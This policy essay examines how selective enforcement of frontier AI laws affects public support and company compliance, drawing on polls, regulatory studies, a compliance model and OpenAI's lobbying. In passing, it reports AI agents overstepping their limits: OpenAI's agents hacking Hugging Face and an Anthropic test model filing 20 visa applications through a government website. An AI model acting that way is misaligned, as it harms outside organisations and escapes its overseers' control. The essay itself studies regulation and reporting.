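Most voters have no duties under a frontier AI law, so when a laboratory breaks it and goes unpunished, they cannot follow its example or conclude that they would go unpunished too. Such a case can only change how willing they are to support the law, the agency that enforces it, or a stricter replacement.

The Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University and Ipsos all polled Americans about this in 2024 and 2025. The table paraphrases their questions.

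| Pollster | When people answered | Question | Answers from US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | August 2024 | Is the greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Pew | August 2024 | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively? | Little or none 62% |
| Pew | August 2024 | How much confidence do you have in companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Little or none 59% |
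| Pew | Early 2025 | Do you trust the United States to regulate AI effectively? | Yes 44%, no 47% |
| Ipsos | Spring 2025 | Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | Yes 31% |
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | Could do more 69%, doing enough 15% |
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or speed up with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, speed up 9% |
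| Gallup | May 2025 | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Some or a lot 31% |

Americans wanted more regulation even though most of them did not expect the government to regulate well. If the same people answered Pew's first two questions, at least 20 per cent of them must have both lacked confidence in the government and worried that it would regulate too little. The true overlap is probably much larger.

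The figures also depend on how the questions are worded. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed, and few will oppose safety when they give up nothing by supporting it. Ipsos found less trust than Pew's 2025 survey, perhaps because people judge "responsibly" and "effectively" differently or because the two organisations recruit respondents in different ways.

Party loyalty also affects survey answers. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress at the time, so some of the reported trust in a regulator is probably approval of the president.

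All these polls predate the Hugging Face intrusion, the state lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry, so they reflect opinion before there was much enforcement to judge. Their questions are also mainly about competence and good faith. Someone who answers that the government will not regulate AI "effectively" may be thinking of elderly senators, a lack of engineers or industry lobbying.

No published poll or experiment appears to measure whether people think officials enforce AI rules selectively, or whether that belief changes their support for rules. The last three steps of the four-step argument therefore rest on evidence from other fields when applied to AI.

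### Anger at favoured firms

Scholars disagree about how distrust affects support for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) argued that distrust increases demand for regulation. Across countries, it found more regulation, and more public demand for it, where people trusted each other and business less. This was true even where people knew that their government was corrupt. People who expect companies to cheat may prefer badly enforced rules to no rules. The AI polls fit this account, since most Americans doubted the companies as well as the government.

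In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues found the opposite effect for a different kind of policy. They asked randomly chosen participants questions that led them to think about aspects of government they disliked. Those participants then trusted the government less and supported programmes to reduce poverty less. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of countries.

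The two results may both be right. The political scientist Marc Hetherington has argued that distrust reduces support mainly for policies that ask people to make sacrifices for others. A taxpayer who thinks officials waste money has a good reason to oppose a programme that she pays for but does not use. A rule that makes OpenAI report its accidents costs her almost nothing, so she can distrust the agency and still want the rule. Her view might change if the rule made ChatGPT more expensive or less useful.

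American opinion after the 2008 financial crisis offers rough evidence of how the public responds when the government favours certain firms. The government rescued the largest banks, and hardly any senior bankers went to prison. In March 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some institutions were so large that they had become difficult to prosecute. Many Americans thought the banks had received special treatment. In a Pew survey that September, 69 per cent said that government policies since the recession had helped large banks a great deal or a fair amount.

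According to Gallup, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41 per cent in 2007 to 22 per cent in 2009. Most people still supported regulating banks. In August 2010, 61 per cent told Gallup they approved of the new law to regulate large financial institutions, while only 37 per cent approved of the bank rescue.

Support for regulation in general, however, fell. The share of Americans who thought the government regulated business too much rose from 38 per cent in 2008 to 49 per cent in 2010. Much of that rise came from Republicans after Barack Obama took office, so party politics explains it at least as well as anger over the banks. By 2013 views on financial regulation were close to evenly split, with 49 per cent telling Pew that the government had not gone far enough in regulating financial institutions and markets, and 43 per cent worrying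 more that it had gone too far.

A scandal at the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had a different result. In 2013 the IRS admitted giving extra scrutiny to conservative groups applying for tax-exempt status. Columbus and colleagues write that the affair strengthened a belief on the right that the state was biased, and eventually led to large cuts in the agency's budget. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reported that the IRS had also picked out applications using left-leaning terms such as "progressive", but the report came too late to prevent the damage to the agency. The cuts left the IRS with less money to audit anyone, including the wealthy.

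The bank rescue made people angry about which firms had escaped, and most approved of tighter rules for them. In the IRS scandal, the anger was about who had been singled out, and Congress weakened the agency. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the bank rescue was not a decision about enforcement. But they suggest that whether a double standard leads to stronger or weaker regulation depends on whether people resent the company that officials spared or identify with the one they punished.

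Opposite complaints about the same agency could have opposite effects on support for AI regulation. Some people may think officials spare OpenAI for its wealth, while others think they persecute Anthropic for its opinions. Both groups would agree that enforcement is selective, but their views on regulation could cancel out in a poll, which would then show no effect.

Researchers could test how the public responds to double standards by giving people different versions of the same news story. In one, a regulator fines two AI companies for the same violation. In another, it fines the smaller company and spares a richer rival. In a third, it fines a critic of the government and spares the government's friends. The researchers would have to ask separately about stricter rules, the agency's budget and its freedom to choose cases, because a person who wants tougher laws for AI companies may not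 want the present officials to enforce them.

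## Why AI companies comply

Unlike voters, companies have to decide whether to follow AI rules. A company might comply because it fears a fine or a scandal that would drive away customers, investors and staff. Its managers might think the rule is right, or feel a duty to obey the law whatever they think of it. They might also accept the cost of a rule only as long as it binds their competitors too, a motive called assurance.

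Favouritism affects these motives differently. When officials spare one company, its competitors lose assurance at once, even if they still fear a fine as much as before. Their reputations hardly depend on the regulator's fairness. Their sense of duty may weaken if managers conclude that the regulator no longer deserves obedience. The four-step argument describes only this last effect.

### Nursing homes and their inspectors

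Some of the closest evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the federal government began to take over their inspection from the states and set 31 standards, including ones for health care, privacy and safety. Teams of at least two inspectors rated each home on every standard. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared these ratings with the homes' chief executives' views of the inspectors and the penalties.

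Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of 410 nursing home chief executives, found some evidence that homes complied better when their executives expected inspectors to detect violations. Compliance did not depend on how likely or severe the executives thought punishment would be.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) then tested whether fair treatment improved compliance. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months, and the researchers asked executives about five aspects of fairness. Neither the combined score nor consistency between businesses, the aspect closest to selective enforcement, predicted which homes had improved. Homes improved more when their inspectors habitually praised good work, and when executives felt they had some influence over the inspection.

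Thirty-five per cent of the executives disagreed that inspection teams were consistent. Yet when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores had a reliability of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many executives therefore saw inconsistency where there was very little, but this did not measurably reduce compliance. Few suspected favouritism, however, and 84 per cent agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them personally. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that fairness might matter more in an industry that is less satisfied with its regulator.

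Resentment can also do damage that inspectors do not measure. The study quotes the director of an American nursing-home association as saying that an owner who thought a fine unfair would recover the money by "cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". Similarly, an AI laboratory that resented a fine could file every incident report on time but spend less on safety research.

Trust had a clearer effect than fairness. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators start with dialogue and turn to punishment when a business abuses their trust. But inspectors trusted homes less when the homes were at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the homes they trusted might have done better anyway.

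These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that unfairness causes disobedience. Other research suggests that fairness matters to certain people or in certain situations. In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis used surveys on tax, social security and policing, and found that fair procedures mattered more for compliance among people who doubted the law's legitimacy. A founder who thinks AI safety law is an attack on innovation may therefore react more strongly to unfair enforcement than one who supports the law. But the surveys covered individuals, and a company's lawyers may insist on compliance whatever its founder thinks.

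*Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* asked people to respond to varied fictional scenarios about corporate environmental compliance and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only where there was direct contact with regulators. If that holds for AI, a company that only reads about favouritism toward a rival would be less likely to lose its sense of duty than one under investigation.

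### Penalties against other companies

Deterrence and assurance both depend on companies knowing what happens to other companies. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose eight serious penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas as the punished companies.

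Eighty-nine per cent of respondents remembered at least one fine against another company, but only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. They judged the risk poorly. The median respondent recalled eight fines anywhere in the country over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those willing to guess the fine in the case described, 68 per cent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

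News of penalties seemed to affect what companies did. In a survey by Thornton and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents said their facility had at some point responded to a penalty against another company, usually by reviewing its environmental programme, and 32 per cent said it had bought or changed equipment. But those who thought detection and fines more likely were not significantly more likely to have responded. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms already meant to comply, and that a penalty elsewhere reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors who cheated would get caught.

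Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 per cent of people would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would comply as long as officials caught the 5 per cent. If most AI companies are like the 75 per cent, visibly letting a few favoured companies break the rules could lead many others to stop complying.

The evidence for reassurance is indirect, however. Respondents often condemned the violators, and 85 per cent thought the punishment in the case described was reasonable, but nobody asked them whether they would have stopped complying if a competitor had escaped punishment. The study also took place more than 25 years after serious enforcement of American environmental law began, when many firms took it for granted. Thornton and colleagues say that news of penalties may matter more in the early years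 of a programme, which is the stage AI safety law is at now.

Studies of behaviour or hypothetical choices suggest that fear plays a larger role. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut water-pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills complied better. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented environmental managers with hypothetical choices and found that they responded as strongly to a larger fine as to a more likely one. Managers may therefore react to penalties even if they cannot describe the odds accurately.

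A company's size affects which motive matters most. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington and Ohio. The electroplating companies mostly had fewer than 100 employees, and 90 per cent of their managers thought the threat of fines and jail strongly motivated their industry. Sixty per cent believed that a plater had to comply or close down. Large chemical companies worried more about their reputation with neighbours and campaigners, and often did more than the law required. Almost half of all the managers also gave moral reasons for complying, though people tend to prefer moral reasons when describing their own conduct.

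Research on Danish farmers is similarly mixed. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that moral and social motives influenced compliance as much as calculation did, and that farmers' knowledge of the rules was critical. May and Winter (1999), in *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, found that the enforcement choices of municipal agencies affected compliance more than the style of individual inspectors. Both results suggest that officials who want small businesses to comply should care at least as much about whom they reach as about how politely they speak.

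### A model of assurance

A simple model shows how a company that cares only about money might respond when officials spare its rival. The company complies if

E ≥ c + (1 − q)s

Here E is the penalty the company expects if it breaks the rule, c is the cost of compliance, q is the chance that officials hold its rival to the same rule, and s is the business the company would lose if it complied and the rival did not. The right-hand side is the full expected cost of complying.

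Suppose the expected penalty for breaking the rule (E) is $25 million, compliance (c) costs $10 million, and the company would lose $40 million in business (s) if it complied and its rival were not held to the rule. If the company is sure that officials will hold its rival to the rule (q = 1), complying costs $10 million, which is less than the expected penalty, so it complies. If it thinks there is only an even chance (q = 0.5), it also expects to lose $20 million in business, so complying costs $30 million and it breaks the rule. The cost of complying equals the expected penalty when q is 0.625.

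The company's expected penalty and its opinion of the regulator were the same in both cases. Uneven enforcement can therefore reduce compliance without reducing the regulator's legitimacy. If a study found that companies complied less after officials spared a rival, it would not confirm the four-step argument unless it also ruled out this explanation.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Expected penalty | Decision |
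|---|---|---|---|
| Officials certain to hold the rival to the rule | 10 | 25 | Complies |
| Even chance that they will | 30 | 25 | Breaks the rule |
| Even chance, but only 10 of business at stake | 15 | 25 | Complies |
| Even chance, with a larger expected penalty | 30 | 35 | Complies |

The third row shows that the rival's treatment matters only when obeying the rule puts a company at a substantial disadvantage. With these figures, the company complies whatever happens to its rival unless s is more than 15. A developer would probably lose few customers to a less honest competitor by reporting an incident to the state within 15 days, but it could lose many by delaying a model for two months to do further testing. If so, uneven enforcement would do the most damage to rules that slow companies down.

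The last row suggests that officials who had spared one company could keep the other compliant by threatening it with a larger penalty, but this would make their treatment of the two even more unequal. The spared company may expect almost no penalty. If its E were 5, it would break the rule even if it were certain that its rival would obey.

The model can include legitimacy by adding the value managers place on obeying the law to the expected penalty. If that value were 8, the company would comply even at q = 0.5, because 25 plus 8 is more than 30. If resentment at the favouritism then reduced the value to 3, the total would be 28 and the company would stop complying. The four-step argument is about this drop in the value managers place on obeying. To detect it, researchers would have to measure managers' sense of obligation separately from their fear of losing business, which none of these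 studies of companies did.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's record shows how hard it is to separate these motives in a real company. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. Part of his case was an assurance argument that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent state rules burdened their American competitors.

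The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that OpenAI wanted coordinated rules, since it had never set out principles for federal regulation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that he suspected the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". A company that wants to avoid the cost of compliance also has reason to say it is worried about its rivals, so the letter is weak evidence of the assurance motive.

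On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted it to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

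OpenAI's request for more regulation fits the assurance motive well. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pays for safeguards and loses time to its rivals gains if the law makes those rivals adopt safeguards too. In the model, the amendment would raise q.

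The same request could also come from a company trying to repair its reputation after the hack, or from managers whose own models had just convinced them that the danger was real. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements could form a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, but he also thought such protections might be necessary.

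OpenAI's next statement is some evidence against the moat explanation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules that would apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups. A company seeking assurance would ask for the same, because it needs the law to bind the rivals that could take its customers and gains little from binding other companies. But the exemption would not help a challenger that had grown large enough to approach the frontier, so the rules could still protect OpenAI from some competition.

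Lehane also wrote that OpenAI now supported some bills it had previously declined to endorse, because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. This explanation may well be sincere, but outsiders can check it only against the company's conduct. OpenAI's support for SB 53 has not settled whether it obeys the law, which the Midas Project says it has broken twice. A company can benefit from asking for a rule without complying with it.

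Fear of SB 53's penalties explains little of why frontier developers comply. The maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial beside the cost of delaying a model, so the law's penalties alone give them almost no reason to comply. If developers still publish frameworks and report incidents, they must have other reasons, such as reputation, duty, or the much larger claims that states can bring under general consumer law. They would then resemble the large chemical companies in Gunningham and colleagues' study more than the electroplaters. Concern for reputation may be enough to make developers meet duties that outsiders can easily check, but it probably isn't enough for monitoring inside the laboratory, where a failure may never become public.

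### Start-ups

Start-ups' public statements about regulation mostly concern its cost. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) includes a letter from more than 30 founders of AI start-ups and small businesses who supported a moratorium on state AI laws. They said that different rules in every state would break companies like theirs, but that they were prepared to support "thoughtful, balanced, comprehensive legislation" from Congress.

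In the same collection, Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, cited an estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost a company more than $200,000 initially and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards. Engine says that a seed-stage start-up, which has raised its first significant investment, has about $50,000 a month to work with, so the initial cost would use up four months of its money. The estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act, and the cost depends on what a company sells. The estimate supports the familiar point that fixed costs burden small firms more.

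The founders do not complain in either letter that officials let large companies escape. In the model's terms, they object to c and say nothing about q. This suggests that a typical start-up is less concerned about equal treatment of its larger rivals than about the cost of its own compliance. It does not show that the founders would tolerate favouritism, because they were writing to legislators about which laws to pass, not about how officials enforced them.

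For most start-ups, E is probably also very low. The electroplaters feared penalties partly because inspectors kept coming back, and one said his shop had improved because of annual inspections. No agency inspects American AI start-ups this way. A founder who expects neither an inspection nor a lawsuit has little financial reason to obey a costly rule, whether or not OpenAI obeys it.

Concern for reputation may not make companies comply where enforcement is weak. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, studied trucking, an industry with many small firms, and found that social norms and pressures could not be relied on to produce good environmental performance. A small AI company that sells to hospitals or banks may face stricter demands from its customers than from any regulator, while one that sells a cheap app to the public may face no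 such demands from its customers.

Ignorance could explain as many violations as calculation or resentment. The farmers Winter and May studied had to know a rule before any motive could lead them to obey it. An OECD paper on regulatory compliance lists failure to understand the rule first among the causes of non-compliance, before lost belief in the law, unfair procedures, cost and weak enforcement. A three-person company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may not know that a state has passed a law about chatbots. If it broke that law, the violation would look the same in an enforcement record as deliberate defiance, and the existing evidence is not enough to distinguish the two.

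### Developers whom regulators cannot reach

Some developers are almost impossible to punish. Officials can't identify an anonymous programmer who publishes a modified open model, and they can't collect a fine from the owner of an undressing site who ignores lawsuits from another country. E is therefore close to zero for these developers. They also have little reputation to protect under their real names, and assurance that rivals will comply would not make them do so. If they follow a safety rule anyway, the most likely reasons are that they believe in it or that a hosting platform requires it.

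If a foreign company wants local customers, officials can threaten its access to the market even if they can't seize its money. But the threat works only if the company values that access more than the cost of complying. When Italy asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data, the company denied that European law applied to it.

Leaving unreachable developers alone is not selective enforcement, because officials have no practical way to treat them like the others, but it can still weaken assurance. Suppose the company in the model has several rivals, and q is now the share of the business at risk that would go to rivals whom officials hold to the rule. If unreachable developers could take a quarter of that business, q is at most 0.75. The company complies only if q is at least 0.625, so it will stop complying if officials also spare reachable rivals that could take more than another eighth.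 Officials who cannot reach every developer therefore have less room to favour some of those they can reach.

The effect of unreachable developers on compliance depends on how many customers they can win. In a 2025 letter, Lehane warned that state rules would benefit Chinese companies. In 2026, Lehane wrote that most open models compete "not at the frontier, but on cost, control, and latency", which implies that a frontier developer would lose few customers to them by obeying a safety rule. Lehane also predicted that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If they do, a frontier developer could come to doubt that compliance is worthwhile, even if the regulator treats every company it can reach alike.

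## Ways to choose cases that people accept as fair

A company has less reason to obey a rule if it doubts that its rivals will face it too. Regulators cannot pursue everyone, so the most they can do is choose cases for reasons that the people affected could accept. Bringing the same number of cases against each group would not achieve this, since one group may contain far more violators than another.

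One way to test a reason for choosing a case is to imagine an official giving it, in the same words, to the company she charged and to the rival she spared. "You hurt more people" and "you did it again after a warning" pass, because either reason would have led her to charge the rival instead if the facts had been reversed. "Your case was cheaper to bring" is lawful and often honest, but it nearly always singles out the firm with fewer lawyers. "You are famous" fails for a similar reason, since a company can't become less famous by following the rules. Random selection passes easily, though it wastes some effort on harmless firms.

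### Published priorities and reasons for closing cases

An agency can state in advance what makes a case worth bringing, which is part of what Davis meant by structuring discretion. British law encourages most regulators to do this. Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, they should be consistent and target only cases where action is needed, and the UK government's *Regulators' Code* (2014) sets out how they should deal with businesses. Nearly all regulators must "have regard to" the Code when they write their policies, which means they must consider it but may depart from it. Parliament later passed a law requiring regulators other than local authorities to report on the Code's effects, but the government's page on the Code lists that duty as not yet in force, so there is little official evidence on whether the Code has made enforcement fairer.

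The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) publishes the criteria it uses to decide which discretionary projects to take on or drop. It weighs a project's likely impact, its fit with the CMA's strategy, whether another body could do the job better, the staff required, and the risks (CMA, 2023). A company that the CMA pursues can at least cite these criteria when it objects. But the risks include losing in court, and the CMA accepts that a small chance of success may be a reason not to proceed. A company that can afford excellent lawyers lowers that chance, so an official could follow the policy faithfully and still go easier on rich companies.

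The usual objection to published priorities is that they tell violators what is safe, and air monitoring in the United States shows that this is a real risk. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the air every day and found it significantly worse when the monitors were off, because polluters cut back briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard.

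The CMA keeps its principles vague and says they do not let an outsider predict whether it would take a particular case. That protects deterrence, but it means a company can't use the principles to show that the CMA should have pursued its rival. A sensible compromise is to publish the factors used to choose cases and keep the inspection dates and cut-off points secret.

Publishing reasons for closing cases helps more, because outsiders learn about violators whom officials spared. Examples include Ofcom's footnote about Trendio and the EU's new duty to publish decisions about AI systems. A published closure can embarrass a company that did nothing wrong, but an agency can describe the conduct without naming the company. One modest reason to expect an effect on opinion is that many of the Australian nursing-home executives thought inspectors were inconsistent even though the inspectors' ratings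 agreed almost perfectly. Published reasons might correct an impression like that.

### Statistics by size of firm

An agency could also report every year how many small and large firms it investigated, charged, fined and let go. To interpret these figures, readers would need to know how many firms broke the rule, or at least how many were subject to it. American water regulators can count the facilities subject to their rules because a facility needs a permit to discharge pollutants. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, report roughly 19,000 permitted facilities and about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions between 2001 and 2016. That is about 3.5 actions a year for every 100 permit holders. An agency could break this rate down by the size of the permit holder, but no comparable register covers start-ups that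 build chatbots.

This kind of publicity can put pressure on an enforcer. Campaigners used counts of unresolved Irish privacy cases to argue that the system was failing. The EU later adopted deadlines, though it is unclear how much the counts contributed.

A single statistic can also hide bias. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a US federal advisory body, describes COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its maker checked that it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but missed that its errors tended to rate Black defendants too risky and white defendants not risky enough. Similarly, a regulator might charge the same share of small and large firms, while most of the cases it wrongly drops involve large ones. Officials who know they will be judged by a ratio could also open a few trivial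 cases to improve it.

### Fines in proportion to turnover

Scaling fines to revenue makes a penalty equally heavy for firms of different sizes. California's frontier law instead caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion.

The AI Act ties most of its maximum fines to turnover, and so does British consumer law. A 2024 act lets the CMA fine firms without going to court, as Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026) explain in *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift in Enforcement Priorities*. The maximum is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, so it is the same for all firms with a turnover below £3 million. The evidence that scaling changes behaviour is indirect. The American environmental managers who made hypothetical choices reacted as strongly to a larger fine as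 to a more likely one, which suggests that a fine too small to notice has little effect.

Turnover is a poor measure of an AI firm's wealth. If fines were capped at 3 per cent of turnover, a laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors and sold $5 million of services would face a maximum fine of $150,000. Even a perfectly scaled fine would not resolve a firm's complaint that officials chose it and not its rival.

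### Escalating sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who also studied the nursing homes, proposed that regulators start gently and get tougher only when a business fails to respond. They drew the idea as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end, and above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally suspension or loss of the licence. A business that starts to cooperate moves back down. This way of choosing whom to punish is appealing because it depends on how a company behaved after it knew what officials wanted.

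The EPA enforces its air pollution rules in a similar way. It imposes high fines on repeat offenders and labels some of them "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimate that if the agency stopped escalating, damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent for the same total fines. To keep the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519 per cent. Escalation limits pollution with lower fines because plants in good standing want to keep that status, so the threat works even on companies that never pay the high fines. These estimates come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on how well the model describes the way plants plan ahead.

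The enforcement pyramid, in which regulators start with mild measures and escalate if violations continue, depends on what officials know. A company that nobody inspects has a clean record however badly it behaves. A large developer with fifty products can collect more violations than a start-up with one, even if it is more careful with each product. Starting with mild measures also suits factory smoke better than an AI model that could do irreversible harm the first time it escapes.

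### Suits by private parties

If citizens can sue violators themselves, an official's decision to spare a friend is no longer final. Congress put such a right in the Clean Air Act in 1970 and later in most other major pollution laws. Plaintiffs normally give sixty days' notice so the government can act first. Any penalties go to the Treasury, but a losing defendant may have to pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

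At first the right to sue seemed to work. Notices rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984, when many people thought the Reagan administration was neglecting enforcement. The longer record is disappointing. In Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's data for 2001 to 2016, only 18 per cent of environmental citizen suits were enforcement actions against private parties. There were 170 of these under the Clean Water Act, compared with 10,500 government actions. The suits also clustered in states with strong public support for environmental policy and active state programmes, so they added enforcement where there was already plenty. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) likewise finds that notices depend on where interest groups are present. *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) found little evidence that the suits make up for lax administrations.

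Private suits can also fall hardest on small firms. Allen Matkins' *A Cottage Industry* (2026) says California groups find targets in a public database of stormwater records, send them template notices, and count on the cost of a defence to make them settle. A wire manufacturer paid $775,000 and a scrap-metal recycler $312,000. In a settlement of just over $325,000 with an aluminium company, $185,500 went to the plaintiff's legal fees and costs. Allen Matkins defends companies in such cases, and it names no large defendants for comparison. Still, suing this way costs least when the target can't afford a trial, and an AI company's advertisements are at least as easy to search as stormwater records.

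Critics add that private plaintiffs aren't accountable to voters. Defenders reply that advocacy groups can't ignore public opinion for long, and that private suits are too few to take over an agency's work.

A private right to sue would have let the Midas Project take its complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers to a judge. Legislators could protect small actors with a tiered rule that allows suits only against large developers. But private plaintiffs could act only on violations they could see from outside the company.

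### Enforcers independent of elected officials

An enforcer whom politicians can't dismiss or instruct has less reason to punish their critics or spare their donors. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is formally independent, but ministers give it a "steer", a public statement of priorities. The CMA must consider the steer but need not follow it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government’s 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA*. This lets elected politicians publicly influence an agency's priorities without choosing its defendants.

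The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) made economic growth its main theme. Hobson and colleagues report that the CMA's next plan stressed business confidence and investment, where earlier plans had stressed competition in digital markets, and they attribute the change partly to the steer. In January 2025 ministers had also replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. A voter who wanted growth could reasonably see these changes as democracy working, while a small competitor of Amazon could reasonably see them as regulatory capture.

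Independence can also reduce legitimacy. The Ugandan farmers responded more to monitors they had elected, and officials whom voters cannot remove may find it harder to claim that kind of authority.

### When the largest violator reports itself

Suppose an AI regulator has a handful of investigators. One large developer has reported that its agents broke into another company's computers, while two thousand small firms have reported nothing. Pursuing only the developer would be easy, since it has supplied the evidence and the harm may well be the worst anyone knows about, but it would teach every other firm that silence is safer.

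A company that hides an incident is penalized only if officials discover it, so it gains by reporting only if the penalty for a reported incident is less than the penalty for a hidden one multiplied by the chance of discovery. An understaffed regulator has more difficulty meeting this condition because it is less likely to discover hidden incidents.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Penalty for a hidden incident | Reporting pays if its penalty is below |
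|---|---|---|---|
| Few staff | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| More inspections | 30% | $100 million | $30 million |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 10% | $500 million | $50 million |
| Both | 30% | $500 million | $150 million |

With few staff, officials would have to cut the penalty by more than 90 per cent to make reporting the better choice for a company. In the last row of the table, they could impose the full $100 million penalty and the company would still do better to report. A $1 million cap like California's leaves little room to punish concealed violations more heavily than reported ones.

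Companies also report for other reasons. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that US law has no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm, yet laboratories have disclosed some of it. They will have noticed, though, how the White House treated Anthropic, which told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force rebuked the company and ordered all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, but named no penalty for staying silent (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

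The criticism had some basis, because Anthropic did not discover events from as early as May until late September. But Anthropic received a public rebuke after disclosing them, while any company hiding similar events received only a warning with no penalty. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Hoefer adds that the task force chose Emil Michael to design the reporting process. Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, so a laboratory's lawyers might hesitate to send him a frank account of a failure.

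Aviation offers the most encouraging precedent. Danish pilots used to file voluntary reports that the press could obtain and prosecutors could use. In August 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutions based on them. Flight safety reports then rose by more than 75 per cent, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because Denmark made all three changes at once, the figures can't show how much the immunity contributed. The immunity also protected individuals, who have more to fear from prosecution than companies do.

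For companies, the best evidence comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, which lowers punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed, and that those that also committed to policing themselves later complied better. But an earlier version of the study found this only among facilities with clean records. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big field, small potatoes* found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, more often a paperwork failure than an emission. Lower fines may therefore bring in many reports but few about serious violations.

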